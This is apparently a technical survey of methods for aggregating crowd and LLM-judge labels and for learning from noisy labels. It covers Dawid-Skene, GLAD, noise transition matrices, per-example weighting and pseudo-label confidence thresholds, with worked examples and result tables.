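Crowdsourcing projects often collect several labels per item from different people. Dawid and Skene proposed a method in 1979 that gives each annotator one error table. It alternates between estimating the true labels from the current tables and re-estimating the tables from those labels. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) points out that the method captures confusion between particular classes but ignores the difficulty of individual items.

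GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, adds difficulty:

chance of a correct label = 1/(1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

In GLAD, an annotator with an ability of 1 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 2, but only 55% of the time when the easiness is 0.2. But GLAD replaces Dawid-Skene's error table with a single ability for each annotator, so it can't represent one who often calls foxes dogs but rarely the reverse. Dawid-Skene is close to global weighting for each labeler, and GLAD adds a number for each example.

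Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, compared both methods with majority voting and with a family of models from educational testing, which also estimate ability and difficulty. The educational testing models gave the best labels on four of six human-labeled datasets, but by small margins. Dawid-Skene did well on photographs of look-alike animals, where particular classes are easy to confuse.

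Wullschleger and colleagues also fitted the testing models with and without the true answers. The two versions gave closely matching estimates of annotators' ability on five of the six datasets. Their estimates of item difficulty matched less closely and less consistently, probably in part because there is less evidence about each item. In the look-alike dataset, each annotator labeled about 2,600 photographs, but each photograph received only five labels.

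A label's confidence is harder to estimate correctly than the label itself. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* that, across 39 human datasets, majority voting was underconfident while Dawid-Skene and GLAD were overconfident. If eleven independent labelers are each right 80% of the time and split 9–2, the majority answer is more than 99.99% likely to be correct, although its vote share is only 82%. If the labelers tend to make the same mistakes, the 99.99% figure would be far too high.

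On a task of judging whether one text implies another, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for human labels was 6.8 percentage points with Dawid-Skene and 16.9 with majority voting. When language models labeled the same texts, majority voting had the smaller gap, at 1.5 points compared with 8.9 for Dawid-Skene.

### Panels of model judges

Research on panels of models suggests that shared errors are the main obstacle. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on three tasks about the relations between sentences, and on preference pairs from a benchmark called RewardBench. On the first task, MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which gives an effective sample size of

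9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

At that correlation, adding judges would never raise the figure above 2.6. Rewording the prompt and using more random sampling made almost no difference, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

| Accuracy (%) | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
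| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Dawid-Skene helped on only one task, and choosing the best single judge would require true labels. Allowing for item difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall on MNLI, or 14% with a finer scale. This is discouraging for GLAD, which estimates item difficulty, but Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and different items may be hard for models. People also disagreed on many of the MNLI items, so some of the judges' "errors" are debatable.

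Other studies also point to shared errors as the cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models took a legal test, and those that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Their majority vote scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so better judges may not solve the problem. Agreement is also weak evidence of reliability here, because consistent shared errors leave no contradiction to detect (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026).

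*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) still recommends Dawid-Skene or GLAD when models often disagree or one has a systematic bias, and shared errors may matter less in those cases. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) instead estimates which judges tend to agree and discounts their redundant votes. Kohli's own correlation-based weights were unstable, closing 21% of the gap on RewardBench but doing worse than majority voting on AlphaNLI.

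### The case for ignoring the noise

Training may not require knowing how reliable each label is. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, argue that ordinary training, which weights every label equally, can be close to the best possible. A classifier only has to find the most likely class, so noise does no lasting harm if the correct class remains the most common label for each kind of example.

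Zhu and colleagues measure this with relative signal strength. If a photograph certainly shows a fox, and its label would be "fox" 60% of the time, "dog" 30% and "cat" 10%, the lead of "fox" has shrunk from 1 to 0.3, so the signal strength is 0.3. It is zero if the most common label is wrong. Suppose the strength exceeds κ on all but a share ε of examples. With n labels and K classes, the worst-case error above that of an ideal classifier is, leaving out constants and logarithms,

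best possible method: (1 − 1/K)ε + (1/κ)√(1/n)

ignoring the noise: ε + (1/κ)√(V/n)

V measures how flexible the classifier is. With ten classes, an ε of 4% and unlimited data, the two errors are 3.6% and 4%. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, had reached a similar conclusion for two classes.

In a ten-class problem, ordinary training can eventually succeed with almost 90% of labels wrong if every example has a clear true class and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes. This holds even if the error rate varies between examples. If the true classes are ambiguous, uneven errors can change which label is most common, and training is no longer guaranteed to succeed on every problem.

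Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that large networks trained without accounting for label noise often memorize wrong labels and do much worse than specialized methods. They instead trained a simple linear classifier on features from DINOv2, an image model that learned without labels. On CIFAR-100N, a set of images with real human labeling errors, the classifier reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for ProMix, a leading specialized method. On a ten-class set with 40% of labels wrong, ProMix did slightly better, with 96.3% against 95.7%. The two methods differ in their features as well as in how they treat noise, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from ignoring the noise.

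The theory also does not rule out gains from confidence weighting. Its lower bound applies to methods that have only the noisy labels, so methods with reliable confidence scores or human checks could do better. The theory covers only the top class, so a model that assigns "fox" a probability of 0.6 when the example is certainly a fox counts as correct. That probability is badly wrong, which matters for preference training with soft targets.

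Machine-generated labels pose a more serious difficulty because a model that always gives the same answer to the same input repeats its errors, so they can't be averaged out. The signal strength is zero wherever the model is wrong, so ε is its error rate. If the labeler is wrong on 20% of photographs, a student flexible enough to copy it will learn those errors too, given unlimited data.

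## What has noisy-label learning found?

Most research on correcting label noise uses image classification. Researchers take a dataset with reliable labels, change some at random, and measure how much of the lost accuracy a method recovers on clean test images. Nearly all the results here date from before 2025, and many come from small networks with no pretraining. The accuracies are out of date, but the comparisons still show how a global error rate can help and what a separate number for each label adds.

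### One error table for the whole dataset

The noise transition matrix T is a single error table that applies to every example, with one row per true class. For two classes with equal noise, it has one free entry, the noise rate. For ten classes it has 90, and for 100 classes it has 9,900.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, described two ways to use the matrix. Forward correction turns the model's prediction of the true class into a prediction of the noisy label, and then computes the loss. If the noise rate is 30% and the model gives "fox" a probability of 0.9, then

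chance of the label "fox" = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

The loss is −log 0.66 = 0.42 if the label is "fox" and −log 0.34 = 1.08 if it is "dog". Without the correction, the losses would be 0.11 and 2.30, so a label that contradicts the model would produce a much larger loss.

Forward correction also changes the probability the model converges to. Suppose a model treats 100 clear photographs of foxes alike, and 70 are labeled "fox". Ordinary training converges to a fox probability of 0.7. Softening every label to 0.7 lowers that to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, the average target. Forward correction converges to 1, where the predicted share of "fox" labels matches the actual 70%. Patrini and colleagues proved that, with the right matrix and a flexible enough network, forward correction has the same best solution as training on clean labels.

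Although the noise rate is global, forward correction treats labels individually. If the model gives the labeled class a probability of p, the push towards that label is

0.7p/(0.3 + 0.4p) − p

The fraction is the probability that the label is right, given the noise rate and the model's prediction. It is 0.95 when p is 0.9, but only 0.21 when p is 0.1. Forward correction therefore works like a soft target with a different value for each label, even though the only information it requires about the labeler is the noise rate.

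### The unbiased loss and its variance

Backward correction changes the loss instead of the prediction, using the inverse of T. It extends a two-class method that Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, had proposed earlier. When both classes have the noise rate ρ, their corrected loss is

[(1 − ρ) × loss for the observed label − ρ × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ρ)

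At a 30% noise rate, the observed label gets a weight of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 and the opposite label gets −0.3/0.4 = −0.75. Let F be the loss for "fox" and D the loss for "dog". For a photograph of a fox, the average corrected loss is

0.7 × (1.75F − 0.75D) + 0.3 × (1.75D − 0.75F) = F

This is the loss for the true label, so the correction is unbiased. But any single corrected loss can be far from F, and much farther as the noise rate approaches 50%. The last column below includes only the randomness from label flips.

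| Noise rate | Weight on observed label | Weight on opposite label | Labels needed for equal precision (10% noise = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.33 | −0.33 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 1.75 | −0.75 | 9.3 |
| 40% | 3 | −2 | 43 |
| 45% | 5.5 | −4.5 | 176 |

The main term in the error bound that Natarajan and colleagues proved grows in a similar way, in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ).

At 30% noise, the corrected cross-entropy loss is the same as ordinary cross-entropy with a soft target of 1.75. The push toward a label is 1.75 − p, where p is the model's probability for that label, and it stays above zero because p cannot exceed 1. Training settles only when the pushes from opposing labels on similar examples cancel out. For example, 70 targets of 1.75 and 30 of −0.75 average 1. If a network can memorize each example separately, the pushes don't cancel, and the loss can fall without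 limit. Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO reuses this loss for preference pairs.

Forward correction has no negative weights, but noise still magnifies its estimation errors. *Dirichlet-based Per-Sample Weighting by Transition Matrix for Noisy Label Learning* (Bae, Shin and colleagues, 2024) points out that an error in the estimated frequencies of the noisy labels is multiplied by the inverse of T. At 30% noise, an error of 0.04 in the frequency of "fox" labels becomes an error of 0.1 in the probability of a fox. At 45% noise, the same 0.04 error becomes 0.4.

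Natarajan and colleagues tested their loss on six small datasets with noise rates of up to 40%. It came first more often than any of the four other methods, but not consistently. On a heart-disease dataset, it reached 83.0% accuracy with 20% of labels flipped, but only 57.0% with 40% flipped. Accuracy usually changed little when they gave the method the wrong noise rate.

They also showed that ignoring the noise can work if both classes have the same noise rate. On a two-dimensional test problem, an ordinary support vector machine with no noise correction scored 90.8% with clean labels and 88.5% with 40% of them flipped. If the rates differ, giving each class its own weight is enough to correct for the noise. For example, if 30% of positives and 10% of negatives have been flipped, a mistake on an example labeled positive should get 1.5 times the weight of a mistake on one labeled negative.

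### Estimating the table

In practice, the matrix T is usually unknown. Patrini and colleagues estimated it by training a network on the noisy labels and finding, for each class, an example it assigned to that class with very high probability. They treated this example as an anchor point and used its predicted label probabilities as one row of T. They then retrained with the correction.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 50,000 small training photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Uniform noise changed 20% of labels to a random other class. Class-conditional noise changed 60% of the labels in each affected class to a particular similar class, such as from "truck" to "automobile". The table gives test accuracy from single training runs.

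| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, uniform 20% | CIFAR-10, class-conditional 60% | CIFAR-100, uniform 20% | CIFAR-100, class-conditional 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.6 | 53.6 | 57.9 | 17.1 |
| Backward, true matrix | 83.0 | 74.3 | 55.1 | 36.8 |
| Forward, true matrix | 87.7 | 87.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| Forward, estimated matrix | 87.9 | 77.6 | 58.6 | 15.9 |

Forward correction with the true noise transition matrix recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to class-conditional noise. Ignoring the noise could not have worked there, because most of the trucks were labeled "automobile". Backward correction also helped in that case, but under uniform noise it did worse than no correction.

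The estimated matrix failed completely on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise. Patrini and colleagues suggested that the dataset has too few images per class for their estimator, but the noise pattern is probably another reason. Each class passed 60% of its labels to the next class in a ring of five, so the images most likely to have a given label belonged to the class before it. The estimator would then choose anchor points from the wrong class and shift the whole matrix by one class. The same ambiguity makes a labeler with 80% errors look like an accurate one with the class names swapped.

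A later method, T-Revision, starts from approximate anchor points and keeps adjusting the matrix during training. These adjustments can make entries negative, which can lead to negative losses and unstable training when the method also reweights examples. *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a university course project, proposed two variants in response.

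A network can memorize wrong labels even when the matrix is correct. *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction* (2023) proposes a lower limit on the training loss that depends only on the noise rate. In the example with 30% noise, the average forward-corrected loss is 0.61 for a network that has learned only the true classes and 0.36 for one that has memorized every label. A training loss below 0.61 is therefore a sign of memorization.

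### One mixing weight or one per image

Bootstrapping, in this literature, means mixing each label with the model's own prediction:

target = (1 − w) × label + w × prediction

*Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (Reed, Lee and colleagues, 2014) used the same w for every example. The "hard" version used the model's most likely class as the prediction, with a w of 0.2. The "soft" version used the full set of predicted probabilities, with a w of 0.05. On a set of faces labeled with seven emotions, accuracy rose from 85.3% to 86.8% with hard bootstrapping and to 85.6% with soft bootstrapping.

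*Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) kept the formula but gave every image its own w. Networks usually learn correct labels before they memorize wrong ones, so wrong labels have higher losses early in training. After each pass through the data, the method therefore fits two overlapping curves to the losses of all the images, one for correct labels and one for wrong labels. It then sets each image's w to the probability that its loss came from the "wrong" curve.

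For instance, suppose the fit puts 60% of images under the "correct" curve, and the heights of the two curves at a certain loss are 0.2 and 1.8. Then

w = 0.4 × 1.8 / (0.4 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.86

If the label is "cat" and the model's top class is "dog", the hard target becomes 86% dog and 14% cat. The curves use the losses of all 50,000 images, and only one of those losses is specific to this image, so much of the method's evidence comes from the other images.

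Arazo and colleagues compared fixed and per-image weights on CIFAR-10 with the same network. They replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the labels with random ones. Some of these were correct by chance, so about 18%, 45% or 72% of all labels were wrong. Each cell shows the best accuracy during training, then the accuracy at the end.

| Accuracy (%), best / final | No noise | 20% random | 50% random | 80% random |
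|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 93.8 / 93.7 | 89.7 / 81.8 | 84.8 / 55.9 | 67.8 / 25.3 |
| Soft, fixed w | 93.9 / 93.9 | 89.7 / 81.7 | 84.8 / 55.9 | 67.8 / 24.8 |
| Soft, w per image | 93.6 / 93.4 | 89.7 / 83.3 | 84.8 / 57.0 | 67.8 / 27.8 |
| Hard, fixed w | 93.8 / 93.8 | 89.7 / 81.4 | 84.8 / 56.4 | 68.0 / 25.7 |
| Hard, w per image | 93.3 / 92.9 | 89.7 / 83.4 | 84.8 / 65.0 | 71.7 / 64.2 |

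With 80% random labels, replacing a fixed weight with a separate weight for each image raised the final accuracy of hard bootstrapping by 38.5 percentage points. This is strong evidence for per-example weighting, but it has three limits.

The same change to per-image weights added only 3 points to soft bootstrapping. If each training step treats the target as fixed, the error signal in the soft version is (1 − w) × (label − prediction), so w only changes the signal's size. Scaling every image's signal equally has almost no effect, and the effect of scaling them differently fades in a network that can fit every label. In the hard version, w sets a soft target, which can keep the network from ever fitting the label. The large gain therefore required both a separate weight for each image and a way of applying it whose effect lasts.

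All five methods reached the same best accuracy at 20% and 50% noise, presumably because accuracy peaked before the methods diverged. Per-image weights mainly prevented later memorization, which early stopping with a clean validation set could also have prevented. They raised the best accuracy only at 80% noise, by about 4 points.

The fixed weight of 0.2 was a weak baseline when 72% of labels were wrong. In *L2B* (2022), the best fixed weight changed with the noise level, so a global method given the noise rate could have used a better value. The experiment shows that per-image weights beat a fixed weight of 0.2, but it doesn't establish whether they would beat the best fixed weight.

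Per-image weights slightly lowered final accuracy when there was no noise, from 93.8% to 92.9%. They also needed a reasonably good model. Arazo and colleagues combined them with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. With 80% random labels, adding the weights to mixup raised final accuracy from 46.7% to 86.6%. But with 90% random labels, it lowered final accuracy from 43.9% to 9.9%, no better than guessing, because the model's predictions were too poor to replace the labels. A modified version, which started with soft predictions and gradually made them hard, reached 68.7%.

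### Weights learned from clean labels

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, argued that telling wrong labels apart from rare or difficult examples requires a small set of examples with clean labels. For each label in a batch, their method checks whether training on it would reduce the loss on the clean examples. The label gets a positive weight if its gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient on the clean examples, and a weight of zero if the two conflict. The method then scales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them in the training step.

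The method requires about three times the usual training time. Its scaling gives a batch of mostly bad labels as much total weight as a batch of good ones, unless every weight in the bad batch is zero. Because the method recalculates the weights each time, each weight depends on a single noisy comparison.

In *Meta-Weight-Net*, Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019) reduced this instability by learning a function that maps each label's loss to a weight. The function is a neural network with 100 hidden units, fitted using the clean examples. Labels with the same loss get the same weight, so the method estimates only about 300 parameters, far fewer than one per label. The learned function gave lower weights to labels with higher losses on data with 40% uniform noise, but higher weights to such labels when some classes were rare. In the rare-class experiments, ten clean images per class were enough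 to train it.

The benefit of the clean examples is harder to judge. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels wrong, Ren and colleagues reported 86.9% accuracy using clean examples, while Arazo and colleagues reported 92.8% without any. However, the two used different networks, and Arazo and colleagues also used mixup.

Clean labels may be more useful for ordinary training than for estimating T. Clothing1M contains a million clothing photographs from the web, about 40% of them mislabeled, plus 50,000 with clean training labels. Patrini and colleagues used the clean labels to estimate T, and forward correction then raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. When they continued training the corrected network on the clean images, it reached 80.4%, compared with 75.2% from the clean images alone, so the noisy images still helped. Any method that needs clean labels to set its weights should therefore be compared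 with one that trains on them directly.

### Weights from the matrix, and resampling

A global matrix can also produce a weight for every label. The formula is

weight = predicted chance of the labeled class / predicted chance of the label

In the fox example, where the model gives "fox" a probability of 0.9 and the noise rate is 30%, the label "fox" gets a weight of 0.9/0.66 = 1.36 and "dog" gets 0.1/0.34 = 0.29. These weights are proportional to the probabilities of 0.95 and 0.21 from forward correction, but are used as multipliers instead of soft targets. Their accuracy depends on the model's predictions, which may be poor early in training.

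Bae and colleagues proposed using the weights as sampling probabilities instead. A label with a weight of 1.36 then appears in training about 4.7 times as often as one with a weight of 0.29, but each appearance counts equally in the loss. They described both reweighting and resampling with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of weights that add up to 1. A parameter α controls how far the weights vary around their averages. A very large α keeps every draw close to the average, which gives reweighting. As α approaches zero, each draw puts nearly all the weight on one example, which gives resampling.

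In their experiments, resampling consistently beat the other ways of using the same matrix. They explain this partly by arguing that random variation in the weights makes wrong labels harder to memorize. They also argue that a small α brings the weights closer to their true values, but this is less convincing because their measure divides the distance by the spread of the weights. It therefore shrinks when the spread grows, even though the average weight is just as wrong.

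### Thresholds from a mini-batch

Batch statistics are a compromise between a fixed global threshold and a weight for every label. Some selection methods need to know the noise rate in order to decide how many labels to keep. Patel and Sastry (2021), in *Adaptive Sample Selection for Robust Learning under Label Noise*, avoided this by computing a threshold for each class in each batch:

threshold = average probability given to the label + one standard deviation

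Suppose a batch contains eight images labeled "dog", and the model gives that label probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.51 and the standard deviation is 0.31. The threshold is their sum, 0.82, so only the first image stays. The threshold rises as the model becomes more confident, and it can differ between easy and hard classes.

Patel and Sastry reported that this method was at least as robust as competing methods and took less time. It needed neither clean labels nor a noise rate, and the results were similar for other positive multiples of the standard deviation. But the method only compares a label with others in the batch, so if all eight labels were correct, with probabilities between 0.90 and 0.99, it would still discard most of them. It also always keeps an image if no other image in the batch has the same label. If only one image is labelled "fish",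 for example, its probability is the average and the standard deviation is zero. Such small groups are more likely when there are many classes. A batch of 128 images has about 13 per class with ten equally common classes, but only about one per class with 100.

### How the ranking changes

The ranking of the levels varies across these experiments. Under uniform noise, an error table adds little, because the correct class usually remains the most common label. In Arazo and colleagues' tests with 80% random labels, forward correction with an estimated matrix ended at 26.2% accuracy, against 26.3% with no correction. Per-image weights helped much more, since random mistakes are easy to spot once the network has learned the main patterns.

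Under strong class-conditional noise, the matrix is much more valuable. It contains information that a single image's loss may not reveal, such as that most "automobile" labels on trucks are wrong. In Patrini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with 60% noise, fixed bootstrapping barely helped, reaching 54.7% accuracy, while forward correction with the true matrix reached 87.6%. They did not test per-image weights, so it is unclear how well those would have done.

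Instance-dependent noise should in principle favor per-example methods, because one table cannot describe errors that vary from image to image. But a network may also learn these errors more easily, which makes their losses less informative. Song and colleagues noted that researchers had studied this type of noise much less than the others because it is difficult to model.

Results on real data are closer together. On Clothing1M, where the mistakes mostly involve similar-looking garments, forward correction gained 0.9 points over ordinary training. Arazo and colleagues' per-image method reached just over 71%, compared with just over 69% for ordinary training in their own setup. A method that relabeled the images had already reached 72.2%. Real datasets also tend to have less noise than the experiments with the largest gains. Song and colleagues put the share of wrong labels in real datasets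 at 8% to 38.5%, whereas the 38.5-point gain from per-image weights came with 72% of labels wrong. With 18% wrong, the gain at the end of training was 2 points.

Pretraining may narrow the differences further. Both Clothing1M experiments used networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. Arazo and colleagues found that such a network could fit the wrong labels within one pass through the data, leaving little time to tell good labels from bad by their losses. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by keeping the pretrained features fixed, and their linear classifier, with no noise correction, was competitive with a specialized method.

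## What have pseudo-label thresholds shown?

In semi-supervised learning, the model produces most of the labels itself while it trains, so their quality keeps changing, whereas noisy-label experiments usually start with a fixed set of labels. A typical semi-supervised experiment uses a few labeled images, such as four per class, and tens of thousands of unlabeled ones. The model predicts a class for each unlabeled image, and a confidence threshold determines which of these pseudo-labels are used in training.

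### One rule for many scores

FixMatch uses a threshold of 0.95. Each training step takes 64 labeled images and 448 unlabeled ones. Let C be the highest class probability that the model gives to the lightly altered copy of an unlabeled image, and q its prediction for the heavily distorted copy. The loss is

cross-entropy on the labeled images + (1/448) × sum of −log q(pseudo-label) over the unlabeled images with C ≥ 0.95

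FixMatch computes the score C for each example, but uses one global rule to turn it into a weight of 0 or 1 for every image, class and training step. Most of its successors kept the per-example scores and changed the level at which the rule is set. Comparing these methods shows whether examples should share a cutoff, but not whether per-example scores are better than one average confidence.

FixMatch averages the pseudo-label loss over all 448 unlabeled images in a batch, counting those it drops as zero. Pseudo-labels therefore have little total weight early in training, when few predictions reach 0.95 confidence, and more weight later. Earlier methods often raised this weight on a schedule, and Sohn and colleagues suggest that the threshold made such a schedule unnecessary.

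### Quantity against quality

Suppose a model partway through training has produced 1,000 pseudo-labels, in five groups of 200.

| Confidence | Labels | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 196 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 180 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 160 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 130 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 100 |

A cutoff of 0.95 keeps 200 labels, 98% of them correct, but discards 570 of the 766 correct labels. Lowering the cutoff to 0.75 adds 340 correct labels and 60 wrong ones, for a total of 600 labels, 89% of them correct. Filtering a weak teacher's answers involves the same tradeoff between accuracy and the number of correct labels kept.

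Sohn and colleagues trained a separate model on CIFAR-10 for each confidence cutoff, using 250 labeled images. The counts below are per 1,000 pseudo-labels at the end of training.

| Cutoff | Kept | Wrong among those kept | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 54 | 5.87 |
| 0.75 | 998 | 53 | 5.09 |
| 0.95 | 981 | 34 | 4.84 |
| 0.99 | 921 | 19 | 5.05 |

One study concluded that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. But by the end of training the models were confident about almost everything, so even a cutoff of 0.99 discarded only 8% of the labels. Test error varied by 0.2 points for cutoffs between 0.9 and 0.99, less than it varied between different sets of 250 labeled images.

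The cutoff matters much more when labels are scarce. *FreeMatch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that, with 40 labels, FixMatch had an error of 7.5% with a cutoff of 0.95 and 15.6% with a cutoff of 0.75. Choosing a good global cutoff reduced error by 8 percentage points, more than any later refinement did on the same task.

### Confirmation bias

A model that trains on its own errors can become more confident in them, which is called confirmation bias. Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 for a photograph of a fox. If that label passes the cutoff, the push toward "cat" is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, the same as if the label were correct. After more training, the model may give "cat" a probability of 0.97. The label would then pass even a cutoff of 0.95, although the model has received no new evidence about the photograph. Similar photographs may then get the same wrong label.

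Confidence can also rise while the predictions stay the same. Wang, Chen and colleagues analyzed a problem with two classes spread along a line, where the model's confidence in the right-hand class is

1/(1 + e^(−βx))

Suppose a model gives an example the probability 1/(1 + e^(−βx)) of belonging to the right-hand of two classes, where x is the example's distance to the right of the midpoint between them and β grows as the model becomes more confident. A cutoff of 0.95 then keeps the examples that lie more than 2.94/β from the midpoint. If the classes are centered at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, the cutoff keeps 3% of examples when β is 1 and 65% when β is 4. The accuracy of the kept labels falls from 99.8% to 94%, even though the model assigns every example to the same class as before. A fixed cutoff is therefore strict early in training and lenient later. Wang, Chen and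 colleagues argue that the cutoff should start low and rise with the model's confidence.

A high cutoff reduces confirmation bias but may not be enough to keep training stable. When Sohn and colleagues trained on lightly altered copies instead of heavily distorted ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to random guessing among ten classes.

### From one cutoff to one per example

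Dash, published in 2021, changes the cutoff over time. It keeps a pseudo-label if its loss is below

limit at stage t = A × γ^(−(t−1)) × starting loss

The starting loss is the model's average loss on labeled data, and A and γ are constants above 1. Li and colleagues ran Dash with γ = 1.27 and didn't let the limit fall below 0.05. Since the loss is −log C, a loss of 0.05 corresponds to a confidence C of 0.95. As the limit on the loss falls, the cutoff on confidence rises, which may be why some papers describe Dash's threshold as decreasing and others as increasing. The rule remains global, and after the start it follows a schedule instead of the model's progress.

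AdaMatch sets its cutoff from the batch:

cutoff = 0.95 × average confidence on the batch's labeled images

AdaMatch sets its confidence cutoff at a fixed fraction of the model's average confidence on the labelled examples in each batch. With a fraction of 0.95, the cutoff is 0.67 when the average is 0.70 and 0.94 when the average is 0.99. AdaMatch also uses distribution alignment, which scales up the probabilities of classes the model predicts too rarely and scales down the others.

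Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, gave each class its own cutoff. Let n(c) be the number of unlabeled images that the model has assigned to class c with a confidence above 0.95. Then

r(c) = n(c) / largest n

cutoff for class c = 0.95 × r(c) / (2 − r(c))

If the model makes 4,000 confident predictions for dogs and 2,000 for cats, and dogs have the largest count of any class, the cutoff is 0.95 for dogs and 0.32 for cats. The reasoning is that a class with few confident predictions is hard to learn and needs more examples. But a rare class also has few confident predictions, so the method works as intended only if the classes are about equally common.

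FlexMatch sets a lower confidence cutoff for classes in which fewer images have passed 0.95. It divides each class's count of these images by the largest class's count or, early in training, by the number of images that have not yet passed, if that is larger. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 images have passed, including 1,000 labelled as dogs. The ratio for dogs is then 1,000/45,000, which gives a cutoff of about 0.01. In a ten-class problem the highest probability is never below 0.1, so FlexMatch accepts every pseudo-label at first.

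FreeMatch replaces the constant 0.95 with a running average of the model's confidence. The average starts at one divided by the number of classes, and each batch updates it:

new global value = λ × old value + (1 − λ) × average confidence in the batch

cutoff for class c = global value × s(c) / largest s

Here s(c) is a running average of the probability that the model gives to class c. If the global value is 0.90 and the averages are 0.12 for dogs (the largest of any class) and 0.09 for cats, the cutoff is 0.90 for dogs and 0.68 for cats. FreeMatch also adds a loss term that encourages the model to predict a variety of classes.

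Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *SoftMatch*, replaced the cutoff with a smooth weight. A label gets full weight if its confidence is at least μ, the running average. Otherwise its weight is

e^(−(C − μ)² / (2σ²))

where σ is the running standard deviation of confidence. Chen and colleagues define quantity as the average weight and quality as the weighted share of correct labels. They present smooth weights as a way to overcome the tradeoff between the two. In a toy problem with four labeled points, FixMatch excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels, and about 16% of the labels that FlexMatch used were wrong.

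If accuracy rises with confidence, though, smooth weights can't beat a well-placed cutoff by these definitions on any fixed set of labels. For any total weight, quality is highest when the most confident labels get full weight and the rest get none. In the pool of 1,000, μ is just under 0.80 and σ is 0.14, so the five groups get weights of 1, 1, 1, 0.78 and 0.36. The total weight is equivalent to 828 labels, and the quality is 81.3%. Keeping only the 828 most confident labels would give 82.1%. Any advantage SoftMatch has must come from something else, such as how the curve moves during training or which examples it keeps in use.

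InstanT, from Li and colleagues, gives every example its own cutoff. A second network predicts an error table for each image, after learning from the labeled images how the model's predictions differ from the true classes. For pseudo-label k, the cutoff is

T(k,k) × P(runner-up) + sum over other classes i of [T(i,k) × P(i)] + batch value

T(i,k) is the chance that the image would get label k if its true class were i. P(i) is the estimated probability that the image's true class is i. The runner-up is the second most likely class, and the batch value comes from AdaMatch's formula. InstanT caps the result at 1.

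If all the estimates are consistent, the model's confidence in label k equals T(k,k) × P(k) plus the same sum. Subtracting the sum from both sides turns the rule into

T(k,k) × [P(k) − P(runner-up)] > batch value

This is a batch-level cutoff on a new per-example score. The score is the lead of the most likely class multiplied by the chance of labeling that class correctly. The difference between an individual cutoff and a shared cutoff on a better score is therefore partly notational.

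Li and colleagues proved that labels passing the theoretical cutoff become more reliable as the estimates improve, but they acknowledged that a very small number of labels may not be enough to determine the error tables. The labeled images may also bias the second network, because the main model has trained on them and so probably makes fewer mistakes on them than on unlabeled images.

### Which step brought most of the gain?

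The table combines error rates from two sources, one by Wang, Chen and colleagues and the other by Chen and colleagues. Both groups used the same software and the same FixMatch and FlexMatch baselines. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. STL-10 has ten classes and 100,000 unlabeled images, some of which don't belong to any of the classes.

| Error (%), with number of labels | CIFAR-10, 40 | CIFAR-10, 4,000 | CIFAR-100, 400 | CIFAR-100, 10,000 | SVHN, 40 | STL-10, 40 |
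|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 7.5 | 4.2 | 46.4 | 22.2 | 3.8 | 36.0 |
| Dash | 8.9 | 4.4 | 44.8 | 21.9 | 2.2 | 34.5 |
| FlexMatch | 5.0 | 4.2 | 39.9 | 21.9 | 8.2 | 29.2 |
| FreeMatch | 4.9 | 4.1 | 38.0 | 21.7 | 2.0 | 15.6 |
| SoftMatch | 4.9 | 4.0 | 37.1 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 21.4 |

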